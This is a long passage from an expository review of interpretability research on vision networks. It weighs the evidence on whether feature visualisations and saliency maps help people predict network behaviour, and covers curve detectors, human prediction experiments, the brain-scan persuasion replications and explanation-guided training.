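Units A and B account for much of the table. Both consist of straight pieces and never fall, so knowing this doesn't help to tell them apart. Knowing a limit on the slope can help, because both have a slope of 2 in places. If the user knew that the slope never exceeded 1, the only possible function would be a straight line from black to white.

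A convex function never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. This rules out B but leaves A and the straight line. At mid-grey, A has an activation of 0 and the line has 0.5, so the user can halve the guaranteed error to a quarter of the range but can't reduce it further. At a brightness of 0.7, A is at 0.4 and the line is at 0.7, so they fall on opposite sides of the midpoint of the activation range.

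The result for weighted sums is more surprising, because they are about the simplest functions with more than one input. Suppose one unit outputs x₁ and another outputs 1 − x₂. Both reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are swapped. But when both pixels are white, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

A regulariser can help when the unit computes a weighted sum of pixels. If the search subtracts half the sum of the squared pixel values, and the pixels can take any value, it ends at an image whose pixels equal the weights. The picture then shows how the output changes with every pixel. Departing from pure maximisation can therefore add information as well as distort it, though real units are much more complicated than weighted sums.

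A "no" in the table describes the worst case, as the impossibility theorem for attributions does. For nearly every function, there is another with the same extremes that the user's rule gets badly wrong. This doesn't show that typical units in trained networks mislead people. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for training to produce, but leave open how often it does. Answering that would require a much better theory of what networks learn from realistic data.

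The researchers did test one related prediction, that simpler units should be easier to interpret. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they measured how sharply the gradient changed direction during the search and compared this with scores from an earlier experiment on how well people understood each unit. Units with smaller changes in the first steps tended to have better scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But a measure of the straightness of the whole search was almost uncorrelated with the scores (0.02), so the researchers treat the finding as preliminary.

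### The case for curve detectors

*Feature Visualization*, by researchers who popularised the method, states that it will never provide a completely satisfactory understanding by itself. The paper notes that optimisation generally gives "just one extremely positive example", whereas a dataset contains images that activate a unit to every degree.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines ten neurons in an early layer of Inception-V1 that seem to detect curves, each at a different angle. It gives seven arguments that these neurons are curve detectors, and feature visualisation is only the first. Three others test the neurons on photographs and drawings, and the remaining three are based on the network's weights.

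In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) asked whether images that maximise a neuron's activation represent its ordinary behaviour. They examined one neuron, 3b:379, across its whole range of activations. Its activation is above zero in only 11 percent of cases. The images that activate it most contain curves like the one in its visualisation, while weaker activations come from curves that are too flat or slightly off-angle. Activations near zero typically come from straight lines. The most negative values, which the network then replaces with zero, come from curves more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred angle.

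Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves at an opposing angle. He did this without knowing their activations, to reduce the risk of seeing what he expected. The four groups separated cleanly by activation.

The researchers then drew their own curves, and some simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. The neuron responded to a wide range of radii, but its response weakened as the angle changed. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one curve detector, its activation gradually fell and the next detector's rose.

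These tests corrected impressions that the visualisation alone could give. The picture has bright, contrasting colours on either side of the curve, but colour made little difference to the response. An image that maximises the activation includes everything that raises it, however slightly, so it doesn't show which parts are unnecessary for a strong response. In the drawings, tiny changes in angle or curvature could also sharply change the activation, which no single picture could show.

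The weights provide a different kind of evidence, about how the network calculates the response. The curve detectors get much of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers, with positive weights arranged along the shape of the curve. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out the algorithm from these weights and rebuilt it as an artificial network of their own. According to Olah and colleagues, a version with every weight set by hand behaves much like the original.

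This is a good reply to the theorem. Photographs and drawings fill in the response curve between the two extremes, and the weights rule out many functions with the same extremes. Geirhos and colleagues say that reliable interpretation needs this kind of additional knowledge. They recommend using feature visualisations to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with other methods such as dataset examples. The two groups therefore largely agree about good practice.

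They disagree more about what the picture proves on its own. Olah and colleagues argue that it establishes a causal link, since everything in the image was added to increase the activation. This is not strictly true, because regularisers also shape the image. More importantly, the argument covers only the synthetic image, and the path check suggests that the causes of activation in photographs can be different. For the curve detectors, the drawings and the weights supply the missing evidence about photographs.

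The evidence from photographs also has a weak point, because one step relies on feature visualisation, the method in dispute. Strong activations are too rare to see on an ordinary plot of how often each level occurs, so the researchers multiplied each activation by its frequency. An activation of 100 in one image out of 1,000 then counts as much as an activation of 1 in one image out of ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the neuron's activity. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and misfires, and found faint curves in many of the images concerned. They found these curves partly by applying feature visualisation to the attributions.

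Curve detectors are also a favourable case. The researchers chose them partly because curves are easy to draw and the neurons are only a few layers from the input. The study took months rather than the week they expected. They say they had understood the basics at first glance. This suggests that the picture was a good source of hypotheses here, but only the other tests showed that the hypothesis was right.

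Other units in the same network respond to several different things. Unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, so the single image that activates it most could easily leave one of these out. Searching for several different images revealed the cars, but even a larger set of images that strongly activate the unit doesn't describe its response to the images in between.

The individual neuron may also be the wrong thing to visualise. Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to re-examine the early layers of Inception-V1. The features these autoencoders find can be spread over many neurons, and some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features. Even a complete response curve for such a neuron might make little sense until someone examined it together with the other neurons that represent the same features.

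### Newer tests against known answers

Researchers can also test feature visualisation on a system when they already know what it responds to most strongly. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied feature visualisation to a model that predicts activity in the human brain. Neuroscientists have studied the brain's visual areas for decades, so their findings provided an independent check on the visualisations.

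The results broadly matched. Images for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, were densely filled with small edges, and those for V4, a later area, had curves two to three times as large. For MT, an area known for responding to motion, all five runs produced streaks that looked like frozen movement, although the search could create only still images. The images for V1 and V2 were sometimes indistinguishable.

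*Probing the Probes* (2025) compared synthetic images with photographs for directions in a network's activations that stand for concepts such as "boat", "cat" and "pool table". The synthetic images exaggerated features of the intended concept and were consistent with the most typical photographs.

Both studies are evidence against the idea that feature visualisations are usually arbitrary. But they only partly answer Geirhos and colleagues, because a network can process similar-looking pictures along different paths. The people judging the likeness also knew what they were looking for, and streaks are easier to recognise as motion when the area is already well known for processing it.

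### Showing the rest of the curve

*Beyond Pixels* (2025), a study of vision in the brain, optimises a three-dimensional object to excite a model neuron, then rotates the object and moves the light while keeping everything else fixed. It shows examples with high, middling and low responses. One neuron responded strongly only to certain shadings of a curved surface, though the curve was visible under almost every direction of light. A viewer who saw only the image with the strongest response would probably have attributed that response to the curve alone.

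*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses computer models of neurons in monkeys' visual systems to predict how those neurons would respond to 1.2 million photographs, adjusted so that differences in contrast don't affect the comparison. Many such neurons are active even without a preferred image, and particular features can suppress them. The study therefore describes each neuron by the photographs that activate it most and least, and records the distribution of responses in between.

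Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to show where an example lies in the distribution of the quantity being studied. For a feature visualisation, a designer could print the activation and its usual range, and also plot how often photographs reach each activation level, with the synthetic image marked on the same axis. A logarithmic frequency scale would keep the rare, strong responses visible.

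## What people can predict from feature visualisations

Someone who knows what a unit responds to should be able to predict its response to an unfamiliar image. Researchers can score these predictions, so they are a good test of the gap between what a feature visualisation shows and what viewers conclude from it. A plot of how often photographs reach each activation level would put the visualisation in context, but it wouldn't show whether viewers understand the unit.

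*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a measure for this:

Explanation utility = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The subtraction is necessary because people can often guess well without any explanation. In some studies, participants give an opinion instead of a prediction. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at pictures of units and features and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each was interpretable. A student could answer "Yes" and still be wrong about what the unit detects.

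### Which photograph does the unit prefer?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people can predict what activates units in Inception-V1. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit on one side of the screen and nine that activate it very weakly on the other. Two new photographs appeared between them, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom, and participants chose the one they thought activated the unit more. They learned the answer after each trial. The reference images were synthetic in some trials and ordinary photographs in others, and some trials had no reference images.

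In one experiment, ten people predicted correctly 82 percent of the time with feature visualisations and close to 50 percent of the time with no reference images, so the visualisations did convey information. But photographs, included as a simple baseline, raised accuracy to 92 percent. People were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average.

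An experiment with 23 people compared lay participants with experts, who at least knew about convolutional networks. The two groups did about equally well (p = 0.44), and both did better with photographs than with feature visualisations. Hand-picked units that looked easy to interpret gave slightly better results than random ones, but the difference wasn't significant. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage.

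Borowski and colleagues also asked participants how intuitive the synthetic images seemed as explanations of photographs that activate the same units. The ratings varied greatly between people and were neutral on average, and some participants found the images exhausting. People still chose correctly about four times in five when using them. The researchers were often surprised by the correct answers and couldn't say how participants had reached them.

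People might choose the right photograph by elimination. If the weakly activating images show corn and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other is probably the answer, whatever the unit detects. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating photographs with images from the middle of each unit's range, which carry little information about it. If elimination did not help, accuracy would have fallen to about 50 percent. It was 60.0 percent for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32.

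Elimination can't fully explain people's accuracy. When Borowski and colleagues showed one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, people still scored 64 percent with a synthetic image and 73 percent with a photograph.

People can also succeed by matching the general look of the images. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar each new photograph looks to the two sets of reference photographs. The program has no access to the unit's calculations, but its scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with human scores, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that random variation in the human scores allows. So a high score on this task doesn't necessarily mean that someone knows which part of an image the unit responds to.

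### Hiding part of a photograph

General resemblance is much less useful in a harder task. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), people saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part.

In an invented trial, a participant sees nine reference images for a unit, showing a wasp, a strip of hazard tape, a school bus and other yellow and black things. The participant also sees two copies of a photograph of a man beside a fence holding a sunflower with a dark centre. A square hides his face in the left copy and the flower in the right copy. The participant has to predict which copy would still activate the unit strongly.

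The correct answer is the copy on the left, because the yellow and black are still visible in it. Someone who hadn't seen the reference images might well choose the copy on the right, assuming that the man's face matters most. Many of the real trials were harder than this.

The researchers made each pair from a photograph that strongly activates the unit. They tried a 90 by 90 pixel square in every possible position, filling it with the average colour of the pixels it covered. One copy of the photograph had the square where it reduced the activation most, and the other had it where the activation stayed highest. Participants needed no knowledge of neural networks, because the instructions described a machine that "favours" some images.

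The task is based on the idea that anyone who knows what causes a response should be able to predict the effect of removing that cause. Supporters of feature visualisation claim that synthetic images have an advantage over photographs here. Photographs of dogs nearly always show eyes and faces together, so it is hard to tell from them which of the two a unit detects, whereas a synthetic image could in principle isolate the eye.

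The study involved 323 online participants and two experts, the paper's first two authors. The main analysis used 50 online participants for each of five reference conditions, all of whom had passed attention checks. Each answered 18 main trials without feedback. The trials covered units from nine layers of Inception-V1.

| Reference images | Accuracy of online participants |
|---|---|
| Nine feature visualisations | 67–68% |
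| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four feature visualisations | 66–67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for one important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The paper gives 68 percent for feature visualisations in its abstract and 67 percent in its results. People did significantly better with any kind of reference image than with none, but feature visualisations had no significant advantage over the other kinds. The explanation utility of feature visualisations was 7 or 8 percentage points. If people either know the answer or toss a coin, 60 percent correct means knowing it in 20 percent of trials, and 67 percent means knowing it in 34 percent. The pictures would then have supplied the answer in about one extra trial out of seven.

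Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the low scores. The two experts had designed the task, and they beat the online participants by only 1 to 6 points.

Zimmermann and colleagues also calculated how well someone would do by following a simple rule, without seeing any reference images. Always keeping the main object visible gave 63 percent accuracy. This figure is an estimate because in 58 of the 180 trials the researchers couldn't confidently tell which copy hid less of a main object, so they used random choices for those. Choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area, such as blue sky, also gave 63 percent. Always keeping the centre visible did less well. The best rules came within about 4 or 5 points of people who saw nine feature visualisations.

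Participants' choices agreed most with another rule, which keeps the most eye-catching part of the photograph visible. This suggests that many were partly judging what stood out in the photograph. People who saw feature visualisations also agreed with one another less than those who saw photographs, even though the visualisations are supposed to be more precise.

### Are larger and newer networks easier to read?

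Inception-V1 dates from 2014, and a better network might have units that people find easier to understand. With more units, each feature could have its own instead of sharing one with other features. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this idea on nine networks, using the task of choosing between two photographs. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

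Neither network size nor extra training data made units easier to understand. With photographs as references, people scored about 80 percent for all the networks, and slightly lower for the newest designs than for Inception-V1. Feature visualisations helped less than photographs in every network for which the researchers made them. The researchers made none for vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to do so.

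People used ResNet-50's feature visualisations much more successfully when the model had been trained to resist adversarial examples, though photographs were still far more useful. The improvement fits the view that the fine patterns in feature visualisations come from the same weakness as adversarial examples.

The most damaging result came from a slightly harder version of the task. The two test photographs usually come from the extremes of the unit's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues instead drew them from around the 99th percentile of activation, so the strongly activating photograph still activated the unit more than about 99 percent of the others did. Accuracy fell close to 50 percent with feature visualisations, and it also dropped sharply with photographs in place of the visualisations. A person who can pick out the photograph that activates a unit most may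 therefore have little idea how the unit responds to photographs ranked only slightly lower.

The possibility of elimination makes networks harder to compare. Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the scores that Colin and colleagues found with uninformative references puts ResNet-50 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26, which reverses the order. The machine score has the same weakness, because it also compares the new photographs with weakly activating ones. Across more than 70 million units in 835 networks, units in more accurate networks tended to have lower machine interpretability scores, but this may partly reflect how easy elimination is in each network.

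### Tests on features from sparse autoencoders

Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers, to avoid units that mix several patterns. They asked participants to click on the place in a new photograph where the feature was strongest, rather than choose between two photographs. In a separate task, participants described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 377 people and about 13,400 responses.

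A clicking score of 50 corresponds to a spot of average strength, and 100 to the strongest spot. The typical score was 86 for a network trained on labelled photographs, and ranged from 71 to about 80 for four foundation models, which are trained on huge image collections for general use. Confidence was a poor guide to these scores, and Colin and colleagues conclude that models "can feel more interpretable than they are". DINOv2, one of the foundation models, had the highest average confidence, at 3.68, and the lowest clicking score.

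The clicking scores depend on the choice of saliency map. Nobody knows independently where a feature is strongest in the photograph, so the researchers scored the clicks against a map made with RISE, an attribution method that measures the effect of hiding random parts of the image. When they scored the same clicks against a map from another method, the labelled-photograph network still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4.

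The study also can't show how much feature visualisation contributed, because every participant saw a synthetic image made with MACO alongside nine photographs and nine heat maps. This resembles how researchers work, but measuring how useful the synthetic image is as an explanation would require a group that didn't see it.

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) did vary the evidence, but the predictions came from a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, not from people. Given evidence about a feature, the model had to choose which of two similar-looking photographs activates the feature more. The test covered 1,000 features, with five pairs of photographs for each.

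The synthetic pictures start from a photograph instead of noise. A program turns one feature up or down inside the network, and a decoder converts the altered internal values back into an image. In one example, the photographs that strongly activated a feature suggested that it responded to pale tail feathers, but it could also have been responding to the birds' pose or to the fact that they were flying. Turning the feature up made the tail whiter, which suggested that it responded to colour.

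The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for features of DINOv3, on a collection of bird photographs and on the more varied ImageNet.

| Evidence given to the language model | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| A written description | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| Strongly activating photographs and altered images | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0 | 76.9 |
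| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 76.2 |

Plain photographs without the feature were the most useful addition. Across four collections of photographs and two networks, they raised accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points. The altered images added at most 1.8 points on top of that, and lowered accuracy in one of the eight comparisons. Errors in the autoencoder and the decoder may limit how much the altered images help. In a check by Gu and colleagues, these images changed the chosen feature in the intended direction only 64.4 percent of the time for the kind of feature used in this test.

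### Recognising a concept

A person can recognise what a picture shows without being able to predict anything about the network. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that explains a classification through concepts such as "yellow beak" and marks where each one appears. In a test of the method, 58 participants each saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to pick the matching concept from five candidates from the same class, each illustrated with example images.

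People chose correctly 72.13 percent of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.47 percent with ACE and 34.32 percent with MCD, two earlier methods. A single random choice would be right 20 percent of the time, but that isn't an exact baseline because participants could select up to three candidates or none.

This is good evidence that ConEx produces concepts people can tell apart. They are distinct partly because a language model first lists visual attributes of each class, and a program then looks for those attributes in photographs. Concepts that begin as short phrases are easier to recognise than whatever groups of patterns another method happens to find. Participants never had to predict a classification or the effect of removing a concept. Elisha and colleagues test the concepts' link to the network separately, for instance by hiding the marked regions, without using human judgement.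 Participants could therefore match the concepts well even if the concepts explained the network poorly.

### Do the experiments treat feature visualisation fairly?

Photographs have an advantage as references when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how networks behave on natural images. That is reasonable for someone checking a medical classifier, but none of these experiments tested whether synthetic images would be better for predicting responses to adversarial examples or other strange inputs.

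The use of extreme activations is a weaker objection, because it mostly favours the visualisations. The researchers chose extremes to make the task as easy as possible, and accuracy fell when they used less extreme activations. The occlusion task is limited by its fixed-size square, which may cover only part of what drives the unit, or cover something else as well, so a person with the right idea could still choose wrongly.

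The focus on single units is a more serious problem. A unit may respond to unrelated patterns, a problem that *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) also raises. If a unit does this, a low score may reflect the choice of unit and not the quality of the picture. Sparse autoencoder features may avoid some of this mixing, but a fair test would still have to compare people who see visualisations of them with people who don't.

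Researchers also rarely rely on one picture. The condition with both photographs and feature visualisations partly addresses this objection, and it brought no improvement. But the study of curve detectors took months, while participants in the occlusion experiment typically spent 4 to 9 seconds on a trial. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that explanations should be understandable, be testable through controlled experiments, and allow precise changes to a model's behaviour. The prediction experiments measure what a viewer learns from the pictures alone, so they don't test feature visualisation as a source of hypotheses.

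Averages can also hide units that people understand very well. Zimmermann and colleagues used their machine score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks. The predicted accuracy was about 99 percent for the easiest units and 60 percent for the hardest, and tests with 236 people gave results close to these predictions. Accuracy also differed greatly between units in the occlusion experiment, where people did well on a unit that apparently responds to yellow and black, and worse than chance on another.

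However, these differences don't support the claim that feature visualisations have a special advantage. The easy units in the machine-score study were easy with photographs. In the occlusion experiment, the five conditions gave similar results for most units, so the units that people could read from feature visualisations were usually ones they could read from photographs too. The experiment tested so few units that it could have missed an uncommon kind for which feature visualisations really are better.

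### A clear picture and a useful one

The blurred photographs in the occlusion experiment are a nearly ideal application of Tufte's advice to erase ink that carries no data. The researchers found the patch that mattered most to the unit and blurred everything else. People did no better with these photographs as references than with ordinary ones, even though the task depends on finding the important patch and the blurring should have helped a lot.

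The evidence is better for Tufte's question "Compared to what?" In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, accuracy rose from 73 to 91 percent with photographs and from 64 to 72 percent with synthetic images when participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images instead of a single strongly activating one. Some of that gain probably came from the process of elimination. Still, the language model in the study by Gu and colleagues also improved most when it was shown photographs without the feature, so designers have a practical reason to show both ends of a unit's range.

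Tufte's rules apply to the graphic itself, but how useful an explanation is also depends on the reader and the task. The same style of feature visualisation improved people's scores by about 30 points when they chose between two very different photographs, and by 7 or 8 when they had to work out which part of one photograph mattered. A researcher who publishes a feature visualisation as an explanation could report its score beside the scores for ordinary photographs and for no picture, and state what participants had to predict.

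## Whether saliency maps persuade people of more than they show

An explanation can make people feel that they understand a network while barely helping them predict its behaviour. Leavitt and Morcos criticise much of interpretability research for this, with saliency maps as a main example. They cite Tufte and agree that compelling ways of showing information are critical for understanding. But they argue that a vivid graphic can produce "a strong feeling of comprehension" whether or not it represents its subject faithfully.

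### From a vivid picture to a testable claim

Many saliency methods emphasise edges, which also attract people's attention. Their maps therefore tend to mark what a viewer would have pointed to anyway, such as the ears of a cat, and the viewer concludes that the network recognises cats by their ears. Guided backpropagation can produce much the same map for a network with random weights, but a viewer who finds the map sensible has little reason to test for this.

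Leavitt and Morcos warn that researchers can also mislead themselves when they inspect pictures by eye. They may unintentionally pick the examples that suit a theory, or read a theory into the pictures as people read shapes into inkblots. Nobody can inspect enough pictures to cover all the networks, images and settings that matter. Leavitt and Morcos would still choose an intuitive method over an unintuitive one if the two were otherwise equal, but they advise being more sceptical the more intuitive a picture feels.

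Their main remedy is to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They develop an example in stages, using neurons that respond to particular features. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" is too vague to test. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" is testable, but finding such neurons would reveal little about what they do. A better hypothesis is that the network will lose accuracy when someone switches those neurons off. The strongest version is that switching off curve neurons will reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. With it, they state a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on patterns spread across many neurons, and specify which result would favour it.

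Tests like these can spoil an attractive story. One group found a neuron in a language network that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative. Another group removed it, and the network detected sentiment almost as well as before. (That doesn't prove the neuron was useless, since other neurons may carry the same information.)

Leavitt and Morcos cite no experiment showing that vivid pictures give people a feeling of comprehension. The charge against such pictures also combines several claims, some of which could be true without the others. Saliency maps might raise people's trust in a network, give them false beliefs about how it works, or make their decisions worse. For instance, a map could raise someone's trust in a network without making their decisions worse if the network deserved that trust.

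### The brain-scan experiments

Psychologists had already tested a similar claim about brain scans. McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, gave 156 students three short articles about invented brain research, each with a conclusion that its data didn't support. One reported that watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, and concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability. Each student read one article with a brain scan, one with a bar chart and one with text alone, then rated from 1 to 4 whether the scientific reasoning made sense. Articles with a scan got the highest ratings, although the scan added no information to the text. The bar chart made no difference to this rating.

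A scan is more colourful and complex than a bar chart, which might have explained the result. So another 128 students compared scans with an equally colourful map of brain activity that was harder to recognise as a brain. The scans again did better, but only narrowly. McCabe and Castel count the difference as significant, yet their test statistic (t = 1.85) gives a p-value of about 0.07 on the usual two-sided test.

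In the last experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", which contained no reasoning errors. Those who saw it with a scan agreed more strongly that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector. The effect sizes in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40, which psychologists conventionally call small to medium.

Other writers gave this result much more weight than McCabe and Castel had. Michael, Newman and colleagues wanted to build on the effect but had trouble reproducing it, so they ran ten replications with 1,971 people, reported in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013). They used the BBC article because it had produced the largest effect. Pooling their results with the original data, they estimated that the scan raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14.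 The original estimate was 0.26 points. In four of the ten experiments, people who saw the scan agreed slightly less than people who didn't.

*Look Again* (Hook and Farah, 2013) reached a similar result with 988 people and different articles. In the largest experiment, agreement with the articles' conclusions averaged 3.72 out of 5 with a brain scan, 3.74 with an ordinary photograph and 3.67 with a bar chart. Scans made research seem more interesting in the first experiment, but not in the two larger ones.

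Neither team retested the flawed articles, so their results don't directly contradict the finding that scans make weak arguments more convincing. That finding now rests on two small effects, one of them borderline. In five further experiments, Michael and colleagues confirmed that people found bad explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying when the text included irrelevant neuroscience, by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. People could therefore still be influenced, but a picture of a brain may add little to an article that already mentions the brain.

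The comparison with saliency maps is loose, because readers in these experiments judged an argument with a brain scan beside it, whereas a saliency map is often the whole explanation. Michael and colleagues also suggest that a scan does little to persuade people who can't connect it with anything they know, such as where the frontal lobes are. People can easily connect a patch of colour on a dog's face with what they know about dogs, so saliency maps might well persuade people more than scans do.

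The replications don't rule out that saliency maps persuade people of more than they show, but they are a good reason to demand experiments on the question. By 2013 the original paper had more than 200 citations and the idea that brain scans dazzle the public was widely accepted, and the claim that saliency maps dazzle people sounds just as plausible.

### Trust in tidy maps

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured trust directly. They asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from three networks. The first network had ordinary training, and the second had adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. The third also had adversarial training, but it blurred its internal feature maps, which made its saliency maps tidier.

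Each student rated maps from all three networks for 20 images, without knowing which network each map came from. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their agreement with two statements: that the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision, and that they trusted the classification based on the explanation. The images came from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The faithfulness score below comes from a form of deletion test, and higher is better.

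| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating for sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Average rating for trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Faithfulness score, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Faithfulness score, Fashion MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
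| Accuracy on attacked images, CIFAR-10 | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |

The students' trust in the classifications rose by more than a point between the first network and the last, while the error rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images more than doubled, from 9.1 to 19.2 percent. Their greater trust could still be reasonable, because the adversarially trained networks cope far better with deliberate attacks, which matters to some users. But the students couldn't tell from the maps that the error rate was higher or that the networks resisted attacks better.

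The study is good evidence that people trust a network more when its map is tidy rather than noisy. It can't show that maps raise trust in general, because nobody rated the classifications without a map. The noisy maps scored about 2, well below the midpoint of the scale, so they may have lowered trust. The best maps scored 3.14, so the average student was close to undecided.

A high rating can't show that a map is faithful, however many people give it, because they see the photograph and the map but not the network's computation. Suppose two networks produce the same map highlighting a shirt, but one relies on the shirt and the other on a mark in the corner. Viewers would have no basis for rating the two maps differently. One student's reason for praising the tidiest maps was "better matches the object", which compares the map with the photograph, not the network's computation.

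Expertise doesn't remove the problem. *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology* (Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues, 2021) compared saliency maps with eye doctors' markings of the signs of two diseases. Guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly change when a network's weights are randomised, did consistently well, and Ayhan and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for retinal images. They also altered parts of the images and measured the networks' responses, so they didn't rely on agreement with doctors alone. Still, a method that picks out visible structure in a retina can match the markings of a doctor looking for visible structure, whatever the network is doing.

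### Training a network to produce sensible maps

If sensible maps were a reliable sign of sensible reasoning, engineers could train networks to produce them and expect better behaviour. Explanation-guided learning tries to do this. Ordinary training reduces a penalty for wrong answers, and this method adds another penalty:

total penalty = penalty for wrong answers + λ × penalty for maps that disagree with a person's markings

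where λ sets how much the maps count.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested whether this changes what a network relies on. The researchers placed Fashion MNIST clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, which are cues that let a network predict the label without using the clothing. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. In the most extreme version, it matched the label 95 percent of the time. The researchers then tested the networks on images with random shortcuts, where relying on them no longer worked.

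Two kinds of training used a mask of the clothing. One constrained the saliency map, either by penalising attributions outside the clothing or by pushing the map to match the mask. The other changed the training images, for instance by showing the network the clothing alone. Constraining the map increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but increased accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Changing the images increased accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less.

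A small invented network shows how a map can improve while behaviour stays the same. Let *f* be a pixel on the clothing and *s* a pixel in the corner square, each either 0 or 1 in every image. Network A computes

*s* + 0.1*f*

Network A's gradient is 1 at the corner and 0.1 at the clothing, so 9 percent of the attribution falls on the clothing. Network B replaces *s* with a function that is 0 when *s* is below 0.25, rises steadily to 1 at 0.75, and stays there. The function is flat at 0 and 1, so the gradient at the corner is zero and all the attribution falls on the clothing. Yet the two networks give the same score for every image in the collection. In both, removing the square lowers the score by 1, and removing the clothing lowers it by 0.1.

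Real training won't necessarily produce this trick, but some of the results fit the same pattern. The improvement appeared mainly in gradient-based maps, the kind the training had targeted. Maps made by covering parts of an image and measuring how the output changes improved by a smaller amount and less consistently, although a real change in what the network relied on should have affected them too.

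In one case with the corner square, Dembinsky and colleagues combined all the objectives. The network became more accurate on images with random shortcuts and relied more on the clothing, and its maps marked the clothing. But the maps' faithfulness score fell, which the researchers attribute to training having shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it shifted the network. The original maps looked worse but gave a better warning, because they pointed to the square.

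They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. A company that adjusted its networks until customers liked the maps would run the same risk.

Guiding the maps may still be useful despite this result. The experiment's shortcuts were artificial, and guiding the maps was more competitive when the shortcut was a tint, which can't be cut away from the clothing. It may also work better when the target comes from physics, as in a study of cracks in materials that used the stress around the crack tip as the target. The faithfulness score is also imperfect. Training a network on the clothing alone made it rely less on a misleading background, but lowered its score for all six saliency methods tested.

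### Whether viewers form false beliefs

Asking people to predict a network's behaviour can reveal what they believe about it, which trust ratings don't do. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran et al., 2017) used this method with a network that answers questions about pictures. Leavitt and Morcos report that saliency maps of the picture, the words of the question, or both did not improve people's predictions. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi et al., 2020) found that saliency maps slightly improved people's predictions of an image classifier's output for new images.

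Someone who knows why a network reached a decision should be able to say something about similar cases. A saliency map that doesn't help viewers do this hasn't taught them much about the network, even if, as a defender could argue, it is meant to explain only one decision.

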